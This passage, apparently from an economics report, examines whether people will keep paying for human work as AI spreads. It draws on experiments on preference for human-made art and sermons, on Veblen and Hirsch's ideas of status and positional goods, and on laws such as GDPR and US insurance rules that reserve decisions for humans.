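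The results for music are less clear. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), listeners' average liking rating was 3.15 for music labeled as a soundtrack, 2.87 for music labeled as AI-generated, and 2.89 for music with no label. The soundtrack label therefore raised liking compared with no label, while the AI label made almost no difference. Listeners may have liked the idea of a human composer, but they may also have associated soundtracks with films they enjoyed. The labels did not significantly change how intense the music felt.

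*Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) compared human and AI tracks meant to make people feel calm or upbeat. More listeners judged the human tracks effective, and this hardly depended on whether the tracks were labelled correctly, incorrectly or not at all. But of the 34 people who preferred the calm AI track, 32 thought a human had composed it. They may have liked it because they believed it was human, or they may have concluded it was human because they liked it. *Beauty Is Human* notes that label experiments can't settle this, because the experimenter tells people who made the work instead of letting them form their own belief.

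None of these listeners or viewers had to buy anything. An AI work rated slightly lower could lose many customers if a human alternative costs the same, or none if the AI version is free. The experiments show that many people care who made a work, but almost nothing about how much those people would pay for human-made work.

### Religion

A few religious institutions have already used robots to preach or give blessings. In 2017 a robot in Wittenberg offered blessings in five languages. Since 2019 a robot called Mindar, which looks like the Buddhist deity of mercy, has preached at Kodaiji, a temple in Kyoto. Jackson, Yam and colleagues used Mindar in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023) to study whether worshippers respond differently to a machine.

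Researchers surveyed 398 visitors who had just heard a sermon from either the robot Mindar or a human preacher. They paid each visitor 1,000 yen (about $8) and let them donate any of it to the temple. After a human's sermon, 80% of visitors donated something, compared with 68% after Mindar's. Visitors also rated the human preachers as more credible, at 3.51 out of 5 compared with 3.12 for Mindar.

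Jackson and colleagues had not randomly assigned the visitors to a preacher, and 62% of those who heard the human believed in God, compared with 39% of those who heard the robot. The sermons also differed. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for religious belief and earlier donations, but a better experiment was clearly desirable.

Researchers ran an experiment at a Taoist temple in Singapore, where a robot preached on some days and a human on others, in random order. Both delivered the same sermon, from the *Tao Te Ching*. On the robot's days, the 239 visitors donated about a quarter less, were less willing to hand out flyers for the temple, and trusted the temple less, so a congregation might blame the institution for using a machine. The study lasted only two weeks, and because the researchers randomized days rather than individual visitors, a few unusual days could have affected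 the result.

A third study removed the robot's voice and appearance. Jackson and colleagues gave 274 participants, recruited as Christians, the same written sermon and told them either that a preacher had written it or that an AI had. Participants then imagined hearing it at their own place of worship. They rated their religious commitment at 6.41 out of 10 if they believed the author was human and 5.41 if they believed it was an AI. Their ratings of the author's credibility differed much more, at 7.55 for the preacher and 4.40 for the AI.

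Jackson and colleagues explain this with a theory from cultural evolution research, which holds that people learn beliefs from those who show that they hold them, especially by making sacrifices. A priest's celibacy is persuasive because it would be a strange sacrifice for someone who didn't believe. A robot can recite the same sermon without giving anything up. If the theory is right, better sermons won't solve the problem, because the audience also judges how the preacher lives.

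Even so, two thirds of visitors in Kyoto gave money after listening to a sermon from a robot that was crude by current standards and followed a fixed 25-minute script. These studies measured a loss of commitment, not a refusal to attend. A temple that couldn't find a human preacher might accept that loss. Over a generation, though, a religion whose preachers inspire less commitment could shrink, reducing its demand for clergy.

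### What people do

People who morally oppose AI also tend to use it less. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that most participants didn't oppose using AI, but that most of those who did said they would keep their view even if AI proved beneficial. Economists usually trust such statements less than revealed preference, meaning what people choose when the choice has consequences for them. But according to Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), people who scored one standard deviation higher on moral opposition used AI 42% less, even where it would have helped them personally. The opposition preceded the behavior by up to 573 days, which makes it less likely that people invented a principle to justify a habit.

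That research also found that a single general attitude explains people's views on AI art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. This is compatible with Friis and Riley's finding that opposition varied enormously between clergy and file clerks. Some people object to AI in general more than others do, but nearly everyone finds a robot priest worse than a robot clerk. If part of the resistance to AI therapists is a general dislike of AI, that part could fade without anyone changing their mind about therapy.

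Chatbots are the most obvious evidence against a preference for humans. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of the research, notes that people increasingly turn to AI for emotional support, although people in experiments still prefer human empathy. Some users form friendships or romances with companion apps such as Replika. This doesn't show that people are insincere when they say they want a human, because someone who talks to a chatbot late at night may have no one else to talk to or may be unable to afford a therapist. A better test is to observe people who can choose either a human or a machine on similar terms. Wenger and colleagues did this and found that people chose the human slightly more often.

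Driverless taxis come closer to a fair comparison, since a passenger in San Francisco can order a car with a driver or a Waymo without one. People who choose the Waymo don't insist on a human driver, and some may enjoy having the car to themselves. However, their choice is weak evidence about whether people would accept a machine as a nurse or priest, because most passengers want to reach their destination, not to have a driver's company. Supermarket shoppers similarly want their groceries more than a cashier's company. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* places cashiers among the occupations where public acceptance of AI is ahead of what it can currently do.

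### How much better would the machine have to be?

Susskind doubts that many people would keep a human provider no matter how much better a machine's results became. Economists call such a preference lexicographic, after the way a dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses later letters only to break ties. A buyer with this preference would always choose a human over a machine, and would compare results only between two humans or two machines.

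A simple inequality shows what is at stake. Let *h* be the extra amount a buyer would pay just to have a human do the work, *g* the extra value to the buyer of the machine's better result, and *s* the money saved by using the machine. The buyer chooses the human if

*h* > *g* + *s*.

Suppose a patient would pay a premium *h* of $100 for a human doctor, and a machine's diagnosis is worth $40 more than the doctor's and costs $30 less. The patient keeps the doctor, because the $100 premium is greater than the machine's $70 advantage. If the machine improves until its diagnosis is worth $5,000 more, perhaps because it catches cancers that doctors miss, the patient switches. The doctor would stay employed regardless of what machines can do only if *h* were infinite.

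The experiments show little sign of an infinite *h*. In Wenger and colleagues' studies, people chose the machine about two times in five even though *s* was zero. Almost all the evidence for absolute preferences comes from statements, such as the answers about clergy and childcare, by people who were not giving anything up.

But a finite preference can last if *g* stops growing, which depends on the task. In medicine *g* can become large, because a better diagnosis can save the patient's life. For chess spectators *g* is close to zero and will stay about there, because they want to watch a human contest more than they want better moves. A machine's result is worth nothing to a Catholic who wants absolution. In the last two cases, a modest *h* is enough for people to keep choosing a human, as long as the human doesn't become too expensive.

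Demand for human therapists and childcare workers is harder to predict, even though both jobs score nearly as high as clergy on the repugnance scale. Parents want someone to love their child, but they also want the child to be safe and to learn to read. Therapy patients want to feel that somebody cares, and they want to recover. If machines became far better at producing the measurable results, many people would have to choose between those results and human care. Some would probably split the job, with a machine planning the treatment and a person sitting in the room. On this reasoning, demand for human clergy and athletes should last longer than demand for human therapists, despite their similar scores.

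A similar argument applies to moral objections. Susskind distinguishes objections based purely on who performs a task from those that also appeal to results. Someone who wants a human judge because judges can explain their decisions may accept a machine that explains its decisions better. Better explanations would not answer the objection that a machine should never judge a human, though even people who hold that view might reconsider if machines were much fairer than human judges.

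The amount *h* can also change. Wenger and colleagues cite evidence that good experiences with AI reduce people's aversion to it, and children who grow up talking to machines may not find it odd to be comforted by one. People could even come to prefer work done by AI. Susskind imagines listeners who value a piece of music because an AI wrote it, and marvel that it draws on all of recorded human experience rather than one person's life. In some of Wenger and colleagues' studies, a quarter of the participants already preferred AI replies most of the time, without holding any such view.

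There isn't yet good evidence of a general shift in taste. Zhao's replication, which used a newer model, found a larger penalty for the AI label than the original study did. But its participants were also older, with a median age of 46.5 compared with an average of 28.4 in the original, so the data can't separate a change in taste from a difference in age. A useful study would ask the same people the same questions every year and also record what they buy.

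### When buyers can't tell

A preference for human work protects human workers only if buyers know whether a human did the work, and often they don't. In the study of calm and upbeat music, 76.5% of participants mistook the calm AI track for human work and 80.4% mistook the calm human track for AI, so they identified the calm tracks less accurately than they would have by guessing at random.

A seller can exploit a preference for human work by passing off machine work as human. Suppose that customers would pay $100 for a personal poem by a human and $10 for one by a machine, but can't tell them apart. If half of the poems sold as human are fakes, a customer who knows this should pay only $55, the average. Poets who need at least $70 then give up, which raises the proportion of fakes and lowers the price further. In the end customers pay $10 and no human poems are for sale, although both poets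 and customers would have gained from a sale at $80. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using the example of used cars.

Suspicion of AI use may already be doing some of this damage. Participants in Rubin and colleagues' experiments rated a supposedly human reply as less empathic if they suspected that its author had used AI. Zhao found a similar tendency, but it was too weak to distinguish from chance. Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, warns in Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that if people come to assume every message is AI-generated, messages may no longer seem sincere. Even a condolence letter that someone spent an hour writing would then comfort its reader no more than a generated one.

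Whether sellers can prove that a human did the work depends on the product. A pianist on a stage, a nurse at a bedside and a priest in a church prove it by being there. Proof is harder at a distance. Chess organizers can search players for phones at a tournament, but online they have to look for suspiciously good play, because a player can copy moves from a program.

Text and recordings are the hardest works to verify as human-made. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, offers a "Human Authored" mark for books, but it relies on the author's declaration. Recording every draft or working in front of a camera would be more convincing but more expensive, and a determined cheat could still copy out a machine's text by hand. Any such scheme also needs a rule about how much machine help is allowed. A novelist who asks a chatbot for a synonym has probably still written the novel,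 but one who asks it for a chapter has not, and customers will disagree about the cases in between.

Preference for humans should protect live, in-person work better than writing, recorded music or counseling by text message, even among customers who want a human equally in every case. A machine can't fake being in the room until robots pass for people. A therapist could repeat a machine's suggestions from an earpiece, but the therapist would still have to be there. Some patients would feel cheated by this, while others might be quite happy, like the participants who waited only for a person to read their story.

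## Does human work keep its value as a mark of status?

Some goods, such as a front-row seat at the opera or a place at a famous university, are worth having partly because other people don't have them. Economists call these positional goods. In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, part of the 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, the economist Fred Hirsch argued that economic growth can't satisfy the demand for them. Even in a country rich enough for everyone to own a car, only some people can sit in the front row.

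Hirsch's definition of positional goods, quoted in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*, covers anything scarce by nature or by social convention, and anything that gets worse as more people use it, such as a quiet road. Everything else belongs to the "material economy", where producers can keep increasing supply. AI and robots would enormously expand the material economy. If human work is a positional good, it could keep its value while the things machines make become cheap.

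### Handmade goods and human time

The economist Thorstein Veblen, in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), explained why handmade things carry status. People use goods partly to show what they can afford. Hand-wrought silver takes more labor and costs more than machine-made silver, so it is better proof of wealth, even though it usually has more flaws. Buyers therefore came to admire the irregularities of handwork, but only small ones, because obvious bungling would suggest cheap labor.

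Veblen also noticed that a thing can gain status when something cheaper replaces it. Candles had become fashionable at dinner by the 1890s, but thirty years earlier, when they were about the cheapest light available, nobody would have found them especially pleasing. A letter written by a person might likewise gain status once machines write most letters.

Veblen's theory also gives a reason to doubt that human work will keep its status. His buyers admired handwork because it was expensive, not because they cared about the craftsman. If competition from machines pushed wages down far enough, human work would become cheap, and hiring a person would no longer impress anyone. Demand for status could prevent this by keeping wages high, but human work confers status only while wages are high. An economy could plausibly settle into either outcome.

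Human time does have a great advantage as a positional good, because nobody can quickly make more of it. If every adult worked full time as a personal assistant to another adult, there would be only one assistant per adult, so for every person with a staff of ten, nine others would have nobody. The supply of robots isn't limited in this way. Veblen thought that wealthy households kept servants in livery partly to display this kind of command over other people's time. More recently, Hirsch's son Donald, writing in the Ferrara notes, counted cleaners and nannies among the positional goods that well-off Londoners compete for, because their supply is limited.

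### The exclusion experiments

Alex Imas's case for the lasting value of human work rests partly on experiments with Kristóf Madarász, an economist at the London School of Economics. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, proposed that people value a thing more when somebody else wants it even more than they do and can't have it. In their model, a good is worth

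*v* + *α* × (*w* − *v*)

to its owner, where *v* is the owner's own taste for it, *w* is the taste of the keenest person who is shut out, and *α* is the strength of the motive. If nobody who is shut out wants the good more than the owner does, the second part is zero. Suppose you would pay $4 for a T-shirt for its own sake, someone who can't buy it would pay $10, and *α* is 0.5. The shirt is then worth $7 to you.

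They tested this first in a laboratory with 118 people from a university pool, in groups of four, six or eight. Participants had earned $15 and could spend it on a T-shirt made for the laboratory's experiments. Each wrote down the most they would pay, and the experimenter then drew a price at random. Anyone who had offered more than that bought a shirt at the drawn price. Participants had no reason to lie, because their offer affected only whether they bought, not what they paid. In some sessions the experimenter first rolled a die to bar between one and three people from buying. The median offer was $2.50 without exclusion and $5 with it.

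Imas cites this doubling in the essay on scarcity, but there are reasons to expect a smaller effect elsewhere. People saw others being excluded in the same room, and Imas and Madarász acknowledge that this may have enlarged their estimate of *α*. They later ran an anonymous online experiment in which 100 people made offers for a print of a painting by one of the two economists. The median offer was $4 if everyone could buy and $6 if a random 40% could not. Imas's essay says that willingness to pay "nearly doubles" here too, but that is roughly right only for the 53% of participants who offered more under exclusion, whose median offer rose from $5 to $9. Another 25% didn't change their offers, and 22% offered less.

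The best test of the theory is a separate online experiment with 446 people. Imas and Madarász told some participants that the three others in their group wanted the print at least as much as they did, and others that the rest of the group wanted it no more than they did. They then varied how many of the three might lose the chance to buy. Raising that number from one to three increased the average offer by 68 cents, from $3.67, among participants told the others were keen, but made no significant difference among the rest. So people weren't just treating scarcity as a sign of quality. An auction experiment with 274 people had a similar result. Bids rose when the experimenter excluded people at random, but rose much less when everyone knew that the excluded people were the ones who wanted the shirt least.

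There is good evidence that many people pay more for things that others want and can't have, at least for small purchases made with $10 or $15 from an experimenter. But none of these experiments compared human work with a machine's. Participants bid on a T-shirt or a printed reproduction, and excluding other people made these items more valuable even though the producer stayed the same.

Companies already use exclusivity to sell factory goods. Imas and Madarász point out that the streetwear brand Supreme sells fairly ordinary clothes in limited quantities at large markups, and that some luxury brands burn unsold stock rather than discount it. They also cite a study of a credit card issuer that lowered the income requirement for one of its cards. Existing customers then became more interested in a more expensive and exclusive card. People don't value credit cards for their workmanship, so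 exclusivity can evidently confer status without human craft.

### Prints by humans and by AI

Imas's argument linking status to human work depends on exclusivity adding more value to things made by people than to things made by AI. The evidence comes from an experiment Imas ran with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for physical art prints. The descriptions varied in how much AI had been involved and whether there was one copy or many. Imas reports that being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made work and 21% to the value of AI-generated work. Imas thinks people see anything made with AI as reproducible, however few copies the seller promises.

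The result fits the theory, but Imas's essay doesn't report the number of bidders, a margin of error, or whether the winners had to pay, so it is hard to know how much weight to put on the gap.

Even if the figures are exactly right, the advantage is modest. Suppose a human-made print and an AI-made print are each worth $100 when there are many copies. If only one copy of each exists, the human-made print is worth $144 and the AI-made print $121, so exclusivity gives the human artist a 19% lead. That helps an artist whose costs are close to the machine's, but not one who needs $1,000 to cover a week's work.

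The belief behind the gap could also change. Photographers can print as many copies as they like from a negative, but collectors still pay for numbered editions because they trust the photographer not to print more. Veblen described limited editions of books as a rough guarantee of scarcity. A company that sells AI art could offer a similar guarantee by destroying the files, and buyers might come to trust it.

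When the work isn't exclusive, experiments with real money give little support for a human premium. Abel and Johnson, in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, asked 654 people to assess a short story and say how much they would pay, or how much work they would do, to finish reading it. People rated the story lower when it was labeled as AI-written, but they were willing to pay and work just as much for it. In the experimental market for games described in *Creative destruction* (2026), buyers would pay 6.8 cents more for AI-designed games than for human-designed ones when they didn't know who had designed them. When they knew that no human had been involved, they would still pay 6.0 cents more, and the 0.8-cent difference could easily be chance.

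People's stated intentions differ from what the experiments found. In a survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by humans. I trust the experiments more, though they didn't test expensive purchases. They also didn't test status, because one person's copy of a story or game didn't stop anyone else from having one.

A stronger form of status demand is the Veblen effect, in which people buy more of a good because its price has gone up. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) distinguishes this from an ordinary premium for human work. It treats the effect as a prediction, noting that nobody has yet systematically documented it for human-made goods in markets full of AI output. Human work could still carry some status without a Veblen effect, since the status might only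 make sales fall less when the price rises.

### From prints to nurses and teachers

Imas extends the argument beyond art to the rest of the relational sector, including nursing and teaching. An auction of prints is weak evidence about these jobs, because a patient who chooses the worse of two nurses may not recover, a far greater loss than a buyer risks by choosing the worse print. Governments and insurers also pay for much of nursing and teaching, and they have no obvious reason to pay extra so that a patient can enjoy having what others lack.

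Having a human nurse also confers no status if every patient has one. It could become a mark of status if most hospitals used machines, but by then most nurses would have lost their hospital jobs. The demand for status could re-employ them all only if rich people hired on an enormous scale, as aristocratic households once hired servants. Nurses may well keep their work because patients want human company, but that is a different argument, which the exclusion experiments don't support.

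Teaching is a better candidate, because education is already partly positional. Employers use qualifications to pick out a few applicants from many, so a degree is worth more when fewer people have one. But the status may belong to the institution rather than the teacher. Donald Hirsch gives the example of MIT, which announced that it would put its course materials online for free, but stressed that this was not the same as an MIT education. Places at MIT stayed scarce, and they might stay just as scarce and impressive if machines gave the lectures.

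Imas's opening example, Starbucks, has a similar weakness. The company decided it had automated its cafes too much and began hiring more baristas. Its chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had persuaded more customers to stay. This is some evidence that people like hospitality, though better seats don't depend on having more baristas. It isn't evidence about status, because anyone with a few dollars can buy the same coffee.

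### Other things the rich could buy

Philip Trammell accepts that rich people will at first compete for things in limited supply, but human labor is only one of those things. In the Forethought essay, Trammell also lists natural beaches, historical artifacts, cleared flight paths for private jets, goods under patent or another monopoly, and new inventions that nobody can mass-produce yet. Someone who wants to outdo a neighbor can buy a beach instead of hiring a butler, and the money then goes to the beach's seller.

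Historical artifacts complicate the idea that status will protect workers. An old master painting is entirely human-made, but the money from its sale goes to its owner, not to a living painter. If future buyers want proof that no machine was involved, a painting from 1650 will be more convincing than a new one.

Current spending doesn't settle which scarce goods will absorb the most income. Trammell notes that mining makes up 1.2% of US GDP, while arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1%, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6% of GDP. Both sectors are small, and either could grow. Trammell and Imas also disagree less than it first appears. Imas grants that land, energy and computing power may absorb a great deal of income, and claims only that human work will remain a substantial part of the economy.

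Trammell adds "contest goods", such as legal services, which people want because they need more of them than their rivals have. Suppose two companies in a lawsuit each buy 100 hours of work from an AI lawyer, and the price then halves. If each buys 200 hours to avoid falling behind, neither gains an advantage and they spend as much as before. Spending on most goods eventually dwindles as people get enough of them, but people can keep spending on a contest even when no human does the work.

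Whether rivals have reason to keep spending more depends on the kind of contest. Once both companies in a lawsuit have found every good argument, more legal work is pointless, and spending on it should shrink relative to the economy. In a war, the larger force might become almost certain to win, so each side would have reason to keep buying weapons however many it already had.

### Status through investment

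Trammell's most interesting argument is that people can compete for status by owning productive assets. Rich people already accept lower returns to own sports teams, racehorses, newspapers and famous restaurants. Trammell suspects that Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk and Jeff Bezos founded their rocket companies, partly for status. In its purest form, the competition is over who has the most wealth.

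The difference matters because money spent on a butler's wages can't be invested to earn a return. If two people each have $1 billion and earn 10% a year on it, the one who spends the whole return on human staff still has $1 billion after a year, while the one who reinvests it has $1.1 billion.

| | Wealth | Yearly income | Yearly spending on staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spender, at the start | $1 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
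| Investor, at the start | $1 billion | $100 million | $0 |
| Spender, after 50 years | $1 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Investor, after 50 years | $117 billion | $11.7 billion | $0 |

At the start, half of their combined income goes to human workers. After 50 years, less than 1% does, although the spender likes human staff as much as ever. Trammell concludes that wealth will become concentrated among people who prefer to compete through investment. Once machines can build more machines without human labor, two such people could in principle drive capital's share of income toward 100%.

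The arithmetic is sound if returns stay high and nobody taxes or breaks up the fortune. The psychological claim is still conjecture, because Trammell supports it with examples of famous purchases rather than data on what very rich people do over a lifetime. Some of the examples count against the argument, since the owner of a sports team still pays human athletes and a famous restaurant may depend on a human chef. A robot-run rocket company would fit much better. Heirs who preferred large staffs to large fortunes would also return some of the money to human workers.

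## Which tasks does the law reserve for humans?

The law reserves some work for humans regardless of what buyers want. In Illinois, for example, companies may not offer an AI therapist, even to a patient who would prefer one.

How much work a law protects depends on what the human has to do. Suppose a doctor takes 20 minutes to read a patient's file, reach a decision and write it up. A law that reserves all of this work keeps the full 20 minutes for the doctor, but one that reserves only the signature might let software do the reading and drafting, so that the doctor spends one minute checking and approving the result. Under the second law, one doctor can handle as many patients as 20 did before, even though both laws require a doctor.

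### Decisions about people

The best-known rule about automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A loan refusal would usually count as having such an effect.

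The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions to the right. A machine may decide alone if the person expressly consents, if a contract makes it necessary, or if EU or national law authorizes it. In the first two cases, according to the paragraph reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, the organization must still offer human intervention to anyone who wants it. A bank whose applicants have all consented could therefore let a machine refuse 1,000 loans, but if 30 of those applicants then asked for a human, the bank's staff would have to look at their files.

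Unless an exception applies, a human has to take part before the decision is made. According to the legal commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, this is an outright prohibition, so it protects people even if they don't know about it. European data regulators add that the human must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, so someone who just clicks "approve" on everything doesn't count.

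Courts have ruled that a person's formal approval doesn't always stop a decision from counting as automated. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a woman whose bank had refused her a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. Although the bank had made the formal decision, the court held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The same year, an Amsterdam appeal court found that the human role in Uber's dismissal of some drivers was little more than symbolic.

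The EU's AI Act sets a weaker requirement. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must build "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring and lending, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, overrule its output and stop it. But the article doesn't require anyone to make or approve each decision, so one person could in principle oversee a system that makes thousands of decisions an hour.

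Remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd, is the exception, because the law does reserve some of this work for humans. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although governments can waive this for police and border control if they consider it disproportionate. The amount of reserved work grows with the number of matches.

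None of Article 14 applies yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending regulation postponed it in July. It will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the rules unless their makers significantly change the design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

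### A coverage denial, step by step

Several American states regulate how insurers refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets only a doctor or another qualified health professional deny, delay or change care on these grounds. A Texas law from 2025 bans automated systems from making such a denial "wholly or partly". Since July 2026, Arizona has required the insurer's medical director to review each such denial personally, without relying solely on someone else's recommendation.

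Consider a patient in California whose surgeon wants to operate on her back.

1. The surgeon's office sends the insurer a request, which an AI system may have drafted from the surgeon's notes.
2. The insurer's software checks that the patient has cover and pulls the relevant facts out of 80 pages of records.
3. The software compares these facts with the insurer's criteria for back surgery. If she meets them, it can approve the operation immediately, because the law restricts only denials, delays and changes.
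4. If she doesn't, the software sends the case to a doctor. It can attach a summary that points out, for instance, that she hasn't tried six weeks of physiotherapy.
5. The doctor must consider the surgeon's recommendation, the patient's medical history and her individual circumstances, and then decide.
6. If the doctor refuses, the software can write the letter and send it. The patient may appeal, and eventually ask the state for a review by independent doctors.

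The human first acts at step 5. Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 requests, and its staff used to spend ten minutes on each, 10,000 minutes in total. If software approves 850 and a doctor spends four minutes on each of the other 150, the total falls by 94% to 600 minutes, even though the law reserves every denial for a human.

The rule can also make denying a request more expensive than approving it, because only a denial requires a doctor's time. An insurer would lose money by paying a doctor $20 to refuse a $15 blood test. This incentive to approve may be the law's most reliable benefit to patients, because it works even if the doctor always agrees with the software.

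The Texas law seems stricter, since it bars software from making even part of an adverse decision. But it permits AI for administrative support, and someone has to decide whether a summary that highlights the missing physiotherapy is administration or part of the decision.

### Do reviewers change the machine's answer?

In 2023 ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna used a program to flag mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the tests a doctor had ordered. Cigna's doctors then signed off on the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they rejected more than 300,000 claims, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. This took about 100 hours in total, compared with the 25,000 hours it would have taken at five minutes per claim. Cigna said that the program sped up payment for routine care, and these were bills for treatment that patients had already received, but nobody can consider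 a patient's individual circumstances in 1.2 seconds.

From 2014, a computer program at job centers in Poland sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in 100. They had little time for each person, and some worried about having to justify a change to their supervisors.

When reviewers rarely change a machine's decisions, they may be careless, or the machine may nearly always be right. A better test is to plant errors and see whether people catch them. In a German experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, and 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced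 radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. Researchers call this overreliance on machines automation bias, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. The experienced radiologists presumably knew that computers make mistakes, which suggests that awareness is not enough to prevent the bias.

But reviewers sometimes override mistaken recommendations. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child welfare hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff, who didn't know about the fault, were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. Unlike Cigna's doctors, who were approving a list, the staff had information of their own from the call and the family's records, and deciding whether to investigate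 was their main job.

Insurance appeals provide some evidence that denials deserve review. In 2023, patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of America's public insurance for older people, appealed about 12% of refusals to authorize care in advance, according to the health research group KFF. Insurers fully or partly reversed about 82% of the refusals that were appealed. The figures include denials made without AI, and patients probably appealed the ones most likely to be wrong. About 88% of refusals were not appealed, so the right to appeal did little to protect those patients.

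A regulator could test human review by planting errors in live systems. Suppose the software is wrong in 50 cases out of 1,000. Reviewers who catch 60% of planted errors should miss about 20 of the real ones, while reviewers who catch 2% should miss about 49, which makes their review nearly useless. Regulators would then have to decide what catch rate is good enough, which nobody has settled. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to set clear standards for when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough.

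Better machines may make the problem worse. A reviewer who finds an error every six months has less reason to stay alert than one who finds an error every hour. Reviewers would contribute less because there would be fewer mistakes to catch and they would catch a smaller fraction of them.

### Licensed professionals

Illinois's law on AI therapy, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, took effect in August 2025. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and each violation can cost up to $10,000. The law treats different parts of a therapist's job differently:

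- AI may not communicate with clients therapeutically or make therapeutic decisions on its own. A human has to do this work.
- AI may write a treatment plan if a licensed professional reviews and approves it. Here the law reserves only the signature.
- AI may handle appointments, bills and notes, though the client must consent in writing if it records or transcribes a session.

Talking with therapy clients is one of the tasks that American law reserves most firmly for humans, since it takes up most of a therapist's day. A therapist can't see 20 clients at once, though automation might save them an hour a day on notes.

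The law is weakest in its definition of therapy, which exempts religious counseling, peer support and self-help materials. General-purpose chatbots also don't usually claim to be therapists, so someone in Chicago can still talk to one about her divorce. If it comforts her, she may never book a therapist, even though the law protects that job.

Nevada passed a law in June 2025 that bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care. Utah's law, from earlier that year, reserves no work for humans. It allows mental health chatbots but requires companies to disclose that users are talking to a machine.

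Older licensing laws often have the same effect without mentioning AI. In most courts, only lawyers can represent other people, and a prescription usually needs a doctor or another authorized professional. The laws don't always specify how much of the work these professionals must do themselves. Lawyers have long signed documents that their assistants wrote, and courts punish them for false citations whether an assistant or a chatbot made the mistake.

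### Roles that only a person can hold

Some laws specify who can hold a position or a right, and leave open how that person does the work.

| Role | Who can hold it | What a machine may do |
|---|---|---|
| Juror in a US federal court | An adult citizen who has lived in the district for a year | Almost nothing, since jurors must decide from the evidence in court |
| Judge | A person appointed or elected to the bench | Research and drafting, if the judge makes the decision |
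| Inventor on a US patent | A human who conceived the invention | Run experiments and help develop the idea |
| Author under US copyright law | A human who contributed creative expression | Produce the rest, which copyright won't cover |
| Director of a Delaware company | A "natural person" | Analyze the business and recommend every decision |

Jury service is the clearest case of reserved work. Jurors must listen, deliberate and vote themselves, and a judge may declare a mistrial if one of them consults a chatbot about the case. The law reserves very little of a company director's work. Delaware lets directors rely in good faith on reports from officers and experts, so a board could approve an AI system's plan after discussing it for an hour. The board would still need to exercise some judgment of its own, because shareholders can sue directors who pay no attention.

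Judges' work is only partly reserved for humans. Many judges sign opinions that their clerks have drafted, so a rule against any outside drafting would outlaw a common practice. In 2023 a Colombian judge consulted ChatGPT while deciding whether an insurer had to waive fees for an autistic child's treatment. Colombia's Constitutional Court later let the decision stand because the judge had done the reasoning himself, but ruled that AI may not replace a judge's own judgment. France goes further on one point by barring its courts from basing a judgment about someone's behavior on automated processing that evaluates their personality.

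Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, tested the rules on inventors and authors in court. He had applied for patents naming DABUS, an AI system, as the inventor, and for copyright in a picture made by another of his systems. A US appeals court rejected the patent applications in 2022 because the law requires an inventor to be an "individual", which the court read as meaning a human. The UK's Supreme Court also ruled against him on patents, and another US appeals court rejected the copyright claim in 2025.

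These rulings let people invent or paint with a machine but withhold a monopoly from the result. If a machine composes a song with no human contribution, anybody may copy it, which matters to a record company but not to a café that wants background music. The patent rule may have even less effect, because applicants can usually name a scientist who worked on the project as the inventor, and patent offices rarely investigate who had the idea.

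### Crews and union contracts

Staffing rules, by contrast, require people to be present, whatever they do, rather than reserving particular work or a signature for them. US airlines must have at least two pilots on every flight. Autopilot does most of the flying on a nine-hour trip to Europe, but the airline still pays both pilots for nine hours. Such a rule can protect employment better than a right to review, because software can't shorten the time a pilot spends on the plane.

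Manufacturers would like to let one pilot fly alone while cruising so the other can rest. The EU's aviation safety agency studied the idea and concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show it to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Because that conclusion depends on demonstrated safety, a better cockpit could change it.

At ports on the US East and Gulf coasts, a union contract rather than a law limits automation. The contract between the International Longshoremen's Association and port employers, which runs until September 2030, bans fully automated equipment, defined as machinery "devoid of human interaction". Employers can introduce partly automated cranes, but the contract ties new equipment to jobs for dockworkers. A crane that moves containers by itself while a worker supervises from a desk could comply, so the contract protects the number of workers more firmly than the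 skills they use.

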